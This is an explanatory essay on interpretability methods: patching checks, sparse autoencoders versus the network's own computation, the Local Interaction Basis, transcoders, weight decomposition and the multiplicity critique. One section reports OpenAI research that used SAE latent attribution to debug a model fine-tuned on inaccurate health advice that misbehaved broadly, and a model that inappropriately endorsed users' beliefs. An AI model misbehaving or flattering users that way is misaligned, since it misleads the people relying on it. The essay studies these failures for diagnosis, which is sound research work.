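The check works with directions from any method and needs at most five patched runs per pair of inputs at each place. A map of the trained effects alone would make "cherished" in layer 10 look more important than "sweet" in layer 8, although the network passes far more of the sentiment through "sweet".

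The check compares only the sizes of effects, so a ratio of 1 doesn't confirm a direction. In the example with Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), patching along either (1, 0) or (1, 1)/√2 has the same effect as patching the whole state, although the two directions are 45 degrees apart. The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 in the tiny network also has a ratio of 1 when the reference is the whole hidden layer. The problem appears only when the researcher copies h₁ and h₂ without h₃, and in a real network she wouldn't know which parts to separate.

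The reference can also miss something the network uses. Whole-state patching measures a net effect, which is zero if two contributions cancel. In the suppressor example, patching both copies of the disturbance leaves the output unchanged, even though the model uses each copy. Makelov and colleagues considered this possibility for the MLP block in GPT-2. They thought it unlikely that strong contributions would cancel almost exactly in many MLP blocks, particularly since similar directions exist in blocks with random weights. Inside the network, the reference can also miss effects that depend on three or more parts of the sentence together.

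The additivity result is a first-order approximation for perpendicular directions. It was accurate just before the output in most models but less accurate inside the network, where DAS sometimes exceeded the predicted maximum. The latents of a sparse autoencoder aren't generally perpendicular, so their effects needn't add up to the effect of patching the whole state, though that effect can still serve as a reference. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested only patching, so their numbers don't apply to steering or ablation.

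A direction can still represent the concept when its ratio is above 1. The trained direction in GPT-2's residual stream reduced the log odds by 140.7%, more than the 123.6% for the whole activation vector, but Makelov and colleagues have good evidence that it represents the position of the names. The heads that earlier research had identified as the source of this information write to the direction. It also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the later heads' attention between the names. A researcher who has trained a direction for positivity could look for the same kind of evidence by checking which earlier components write to it and which later ones read from it.

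## Features of the activations and features of the computation

Training a direction on its effect takes the network's later layers into account, but it can find a direction that the network doesn't normally use. Ordinary sparse autoencoders have the opposite weakness, because their training objective depends only on the activation vectors at one layer and not on what later layers do with them. *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from Apollo Research, argues that sparse autoencoders are therefore likely to learn features of the activations instead of features of the model. Features of the activations describe the activation vectors as briefly as possible, whereas features of the model give the simplest graph of how the network computes each quantity from earlier ones.

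A network with two hidden values illustrates the difference. Let h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), and let the output be h₁ + h₂, which equals |x|. The output depends only on the component of the activations along (1, 1). But every activation vector lies on one of the two axes, so the sparsest dictionary has one latent for positive inputs and one for negative inputs. If x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the first principal component points along (1, −1) and accounts for 80% of the variance, but changing the activations along this direction doesn't change the output.

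The post's version approximates x² with ten neurons, which leaves nine dimensions that don't affect the output. The relevant direction is easy to find because the layer has only one outgoing weight vector. It would be much harder to find in an MLP layer that computes 80,000 such functions with 40,000 neurons, since the ten-dimensional subspaces would overlap. A dictionary could then divide each subspace into several directions that respond to related inputs, and so look meaningful, but don't match the directions the next layer uses.

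Sparsity can also combine features that the network keeps separate. Suppose later layers read colour and shape independently, and the data contain red and blue squares and circles. Four latents such as "red square" need only one active latent per object, while separate latents for colour and shape need two. Training favours whichever set needs fewer active latents, regardless of how later layers use the features, so here it favours the combinations, as it does in absorption. In a richer space the preference can reverse. If three features of one kind and three of another are active at once, the combinations need nine active latents and the separate features need only six.

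### A thousand animals and fifty attributes

Sometimes no dictionary can match everything that the later layers read. Suppose a language model represents 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional subspace whose perpendicular axes stand for attributes such as size and furriness. The direction for "elephant" is then a sum of attributes with coefficients of about 1/√50 = 0.14. One circuit (a part of the network that does one job) reads the elephant direction to recall facts about elephants. Another reads the furriness axis to predict whether an animal will trigger someone's allergies.

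The same activation vector can be written in two ways,

a = Σ c_i f_i = Σ s_j u_j,

where the f_i are the 1,000 animal directions and the u_j are the 50 attributes. For a text about an elephant, the first sum has one non-zero term and the second has about fifty, so a sparse dictionary would normally contain the animals. Using both sums at once would give 2a. A dictionary with all 1,050 directions could halve every coefficient, but then its activations would no longer equal the values that the circuits read.

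The attributions depend on which dictionary the researcher uses:

| Dictionary | Elephant circuit, on a text about an elephant | Furriness circuit, over many texts |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | All on one latent | Divided among up to 1,000 animals |
| Attributes | About 2% on each of 50 latents | All on one latent |
| Both, with halved coefficients | 50% on "elephant", about 1% on each attribute | 50% on furriness, 50% divided among the animals |

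For the elephant circuit, the effective number of coordinates is 1, about 50 and about 14 respectively. With the animal dictionary, the furriness circuit seems to store separate facts about cats, dogs and rabbits, although it applies a single rule. Comparing the shares across texts wouldn't reveal this, because the shares change with the animals each text mentions, whereas they stay the same from text to text when the coordinates are only rotated.

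The elephant circuit in this example reads one particular combination of attributes, and a list of fifty weights hides that. One could object that the attributes are the real units, since the model can't represent an elephant apart from its usual attributes. But the same argument would make neurons the real units, because every direction is a combination of neurons. If further training added a new attribute, such as an animal's value in Scrabble, new circuits might include it in "elephant" while old circuits would not. The old circuits would still read the original combination, and a good method should show the old and new elephant directions as two related features. The example is hypothetical and doesn't establish how often real models work this way.

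### Whether the difference matters

In the discussion of the Apollo post, one commenter argued that such dictionaries still find the right underlying features but divide them differently, and that a researcher may be able to work out the network's own division from its later computation. The Apollo researchers replied that the same defence applies equally to neurons, which reproduce the activations exactly. The whole job of a decomposition is to work out the network's division, which requires information about later computation. The commenter answered that people can understand "red square", unlike a list of neuron activations, so a dictionary of such features would still be a great advance. The commenter also thought it would misrepresent nothing, because the attributions of "red square" and "red circle" together should match the attribution of "red".

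Both sides make valid points, but adding up attributions only helps a researcher who knows which latents to add. She needs only two latents for colours and shapes, but for furriness she would need the right coefficients for up to 1,000 animals.

Another suggestion was to test each direction by intervening on it. The Apollo researchers granted that this gives some evidence, but asked how to distinguish a true feature from a direction that is merely close to it. They also agreed that their examples don't prove the approach is hopeless, which is why they put "may" in the title.

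### Latents that detect and latents that produce

The input and output scores of Arad and colleagues separate latents that detect a word from latents that promote it. Latents in the middle layers scored low on both, so they may do intermediate work that neither score measures. The few latents that scored high on both often promoted a word that tends to appear with the detected one. For example, amplifying a latent for "contact" made the model write "lenses".

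The benefit of selecting latents by their output scores is smaller than the headline figure of two to three times, which compares the selected latents with an earlier published result. When Arad and colleagues reran the benchmark without selection, the latents scored 0.293 in layer 20 and 0.387 in layer 31. The strictest selection raised these scores to 0.546 and 0.470, improvements of 86% and 21%. Prompting the model instead scored about 1.07 in the earlier study.

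In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a latent has the same effect each time it is active. They removed one latent at a time from the reconstruction in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and recorded how the scores of all possible next words changed. Repeating this for up to 64 texts gave a set of change vectors for each latent. If the vectors have a high average cosine similarity, the latent changes the output in a consistent direction.

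They distinguished two kinds of latent. Value-like latents help with stored facts, here the country of a city. Pointer-like latents help with operations on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying a word. The results for the value-like latents were:

| | ReLU | Top-K | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents selected | 12,900 | 2,828 | 3,654 |
| With enough non-zero effects to analyse | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |
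| One consistent direction | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| Some other low-dimensional structure | 14.0% | 36.3% | 30.3% |

(The percentages refer to the latents with enough effects.)

Consistent effects were also rare among the pointer-like latents. Of 239 selections across four tasks, only 80 had effects that fit any category, and 74 of those were diffuse. These latents still matter for accuracy. In one task, the prompt assigns labels to groups of words, and the model must label a new list. Removing nine Top-K latents lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. A diffuse effect is expected from a latent that helps to copy words, because it has to promote "apple" in one text and "car" in another.

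The figures for value-like latents probably understate how common consistent effects are. The 12,900 ReLU latents are a fifth of the dictionary, and few of them are likely to be related to countries. All the experiments also used one layer of one model. Still, each latent adds a fixed direction to the activation vector, so the variation in its effects must come from the later layers, which are not used to train an ordinary SAE.

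### A basis built from activations and gradients

An obvious remedy is to include the later layers when choosing the basis. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, do this with gradients. Starting from the last layer and working backwards, they apply these steps to each layer:

1. Subtract the mean activation, rotate to the principal components and drop those with almost no variance.
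2. Rescale the remaining coordinates so that each has a variance of 1.
3. For every input, compute the Jacobian J, the matrix of gradients of the next layer's features with respect to these coordinates.
4. Rotate to the eigenvectors of the average of JᵀJ. Drop those with eigenvalues near zero, and scale the others by how strongly the next layer responds to them.

In the network that computes |x|, the gradient always points along (1, 1). The method therefore keeps that direction and drops (1, −1), which PCA ranks first.

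The method also worked fairly well on small trained networks. In five transformers that add numbers modulo 113, about 14 principal components in the middle layers seemed irrelevant to the output, compared with 3 directions in the new basis. In networks that classify small images, the method found a single direction that separated animals from vehicles, while PCA smeared this distinction over several directions. Used as a classifier, the direction in the final layer ranked a random animal and a random vehicle correctly 93.2% of the time, compared with 94.6% for the whole network.

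Bushnaq and colleagues then replaced the activity along this direction with its average for the true category, which raised the network's accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%. Some gain is unsurprising because the edit supplies part of the right answer. But the category explained only 54% of the variance along the direction, and discarding the rest did no obvious harm, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise and not a second feature.

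The method failed on language models. In GPT-2 small, the first four directions tracked a word's position in the text, but most others were hard to interpret, and PCA's directions were about as interpretable. In both bases, the researchers could remove 80 to 95% of the connections between features before the loss rose by 0.1, and the new basis did only slightly better. They suspect that language models have more features than dimensions, which no basis of this kind can represent. In the animal example, circuits read 1,000 directions, but a 50-dimensional basis has only 50 coordinates.

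### Dictionaries trained on later activity

A transcoder is a sparse dictionary with the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it is trained to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input instead of reconstructing the input. A crosscoder uses activations from several layers. An end-to-end SAE is trained to preserve the model's final output when its reconstruction replaces the activation vector. The training objectives of these methods place less weight on activity that later layers do not use.

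Transcoders don't fully solve the problem, because sparsity still influences how they divide up the computation. A transcoder for |x| would have one latent for positive inputs and another for negative inputs, both writing to the same output. For x², it would need many latents to approximate the curve. Transcoders can also pick up structure that comes from the data rather than from the block's computation. If the inputs lie on a complicated curve and the block only rotates them, the outputs also lie on a curve, and the transcoder may divide it into pieces that don't correspond to anything in the network's computation. The Apollo researchers agree that standard transcoders and crosscoders have problems similar to those of SAEs. An alternative is to train a dictionary to make the attributions sparse, but one of the Apollo researchers found a similar objective brittle and hard to train in a related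 project.

### Decomposing the weights

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) decompose the network's weights instead of its activations. The components must add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible.

This suits the animals. Let e be the elephant direction and u the furriness axis, and suppose a weight matrix contains just the two circuits:

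W = p eᵀ + q uᵀ.

The first component reads the elephant direction and writes p, which leads to facts about elephants. The second reads furriness and writes q, which leads to allergies. Because the components have to add up to W rather than to the activation vector, e and u can come from different sets of directions. Each circuit then has one component instead of dozens or hundreds of connections. Adding up to W isn't enough to determine the components, since there are infinitely many ways to divide W into two parts. The requirement that each input needs few components is meant to select the right division.

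Researchers have gradually applied the idea to larger networks. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), Christensen and Smith extended the later method from *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) to transformers. In a toy model that continues repeated sequences, they recovered the expected two-step circuit. In GPT-2 small, they found components for concepts such as "golf" and "basketball".

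*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) decomposes a complete four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It divides the model's 24 weight matrices into 38,912 components, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. About 10,000 remained in use, with an average of 205 per position in the text, or between eight and nine per matrix. According to the summary on the Alignment Forum, the method works on attention layers, where SAEs and transcoders have struggled, and adversarial ablation, which looks for especially damaging removals, seemed important for finding the components that the output actually depends on.

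These numbers show that a sparse decomposition of a small language model is possible, but not that every component has a clear meaning. Nor can researchers learn what a component is about from its weights alone. As a commenter on the Apollo post pointed out, someone could know all the weights of a classifier that separates A from B without knowing what A and B are. Researchers still have to name components by looking at the inputs on which the network uses them, and those names can be wrong, as the names of latents can.

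### Choosing latents by attribution

A researcher who already has an SAE can take the computation into account with less work by changing how she selects latents. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. Their team had previously compared a misbehaving model with a well-behaved one and selected the latents whose activations differed most. Those latents don't necessarily cause the misbehaviour, and the comparison requires two closely related models.

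The new method uses one model and pairs of answers to the same prompt, one with the unwanted behaviour and one without. For each answer, it scores a latent with decoder direction d by

δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d),

where a is the activation vector at a token of the prompt, ā is the average activation vector over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the answer's loss. The score estimates how much the loss would rise if the activity along d returned to its average. They average it over the prompt's tokens, subtract the score for the good answer from the score for the bad one, and average the differences over all pairs.

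One test used a model that OpenAI had trained to give inaccurate health information, which made it misbehave more broadly. The method used 35 pairs of answers to select latents, including ones whose directions promote words such as "outrage", "murdering", "fraudulent" and "hypocrisy". Another test used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs inappropriately. In both tests, choosing the 100 latents with the largest attribution differences found more that could steer a model towards or away from the behaviour than choosing the 100 with the largest activation differences.

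The same latent ranked first in both tests. It promotes words such as "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and it is most active on heated political argument, so the researchers named it "provocative". Steering with it also had a larger effect than steering with any other selected latent, increasing misaligned answers by 53% and inappropriate endorsement by 40%. This is good evidence that one direction can produce both behaviours but, as in other steering experiments, weaker evidence that the direction causes them in normal use.

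The 100 latents on the list also may not represent 100 separate causes. The formula ignores the SAE's encoder and measures activity by projecting onto d, so a latent can get a score even when it is inactive. If a single direction were responsible, a latent at 30 degrees to it would still get 75% of the full score. OpenAI typically uses SAEs with two million latents, many of which may point in similar directions. A sensible first check would be to sort the selected latents by the similarity of their directions. The formula is also a first-order estimate, so it can fail where the gradient changes quickly. Dupre la Tour and Mossing suggest integrated gradients or layer-wise relevance propagation for those cases.

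### Whether any basis is the network's own

All these remedies assume that there are features to find. Srinivas, in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, disputes this. Training constrains only a network's outputs, and many different internal representations can produce the same outputs. For example, one can replace an activation vector a with Ma, for any invertible matrix M, and replace the next layer's weights W with WM⁻¹. The next layer then receives

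WM⁻¹Ma = Wa,

exactly as before. In the network for |x|, multiplying h₁ by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the output unchanged. But the first principal component, which used to point along (1, −1), now almost coincides with the first neuron.

Srinivas regards favoured bases and linear concept directions as accidental structure that interpretability shouldn't rely on. Gradients have a similar problem, since two models can agree on infinitely many inputs and still have very different gradients. Srinivas therefore proposes constraining models during training. Making a model smoother gives its gradients more structure, but which constraints would do the same for features is still an open question.

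The argument shows that a direction isn't a property of the input-output function, but not that everything inside a network is arbitrary. If a circuit computes w · a, the transformed circuit applies wM⁻¹ to Ma and gets the same number. The allergy circuit therefore receives the same amount of furriness even though the furriness direction changes. The Local Interaction Basis relies on this invariance. Rescaling to equal variances undoes everything in M except a rotation, and the gradients then determine the rotation, so the method returns |x| in both versions of the small network. Its failure on GPT-2 shows that a basis can be stable in this way without being useful.

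Srinivas also considers more complicated transformations, which can make a representation unintelligible. A later layer would have to undo such a transformation before using the result, so the new network would perform a different computation even if its outputs were the same. A researcher who wants to explain one network can reasonably treat the two networks differently. But the animal example is still a problem for her, because two circuits in the same layer can read from different sets of directions. She may be able to establish what each circuit reads even if the layer has no single correct list of features.
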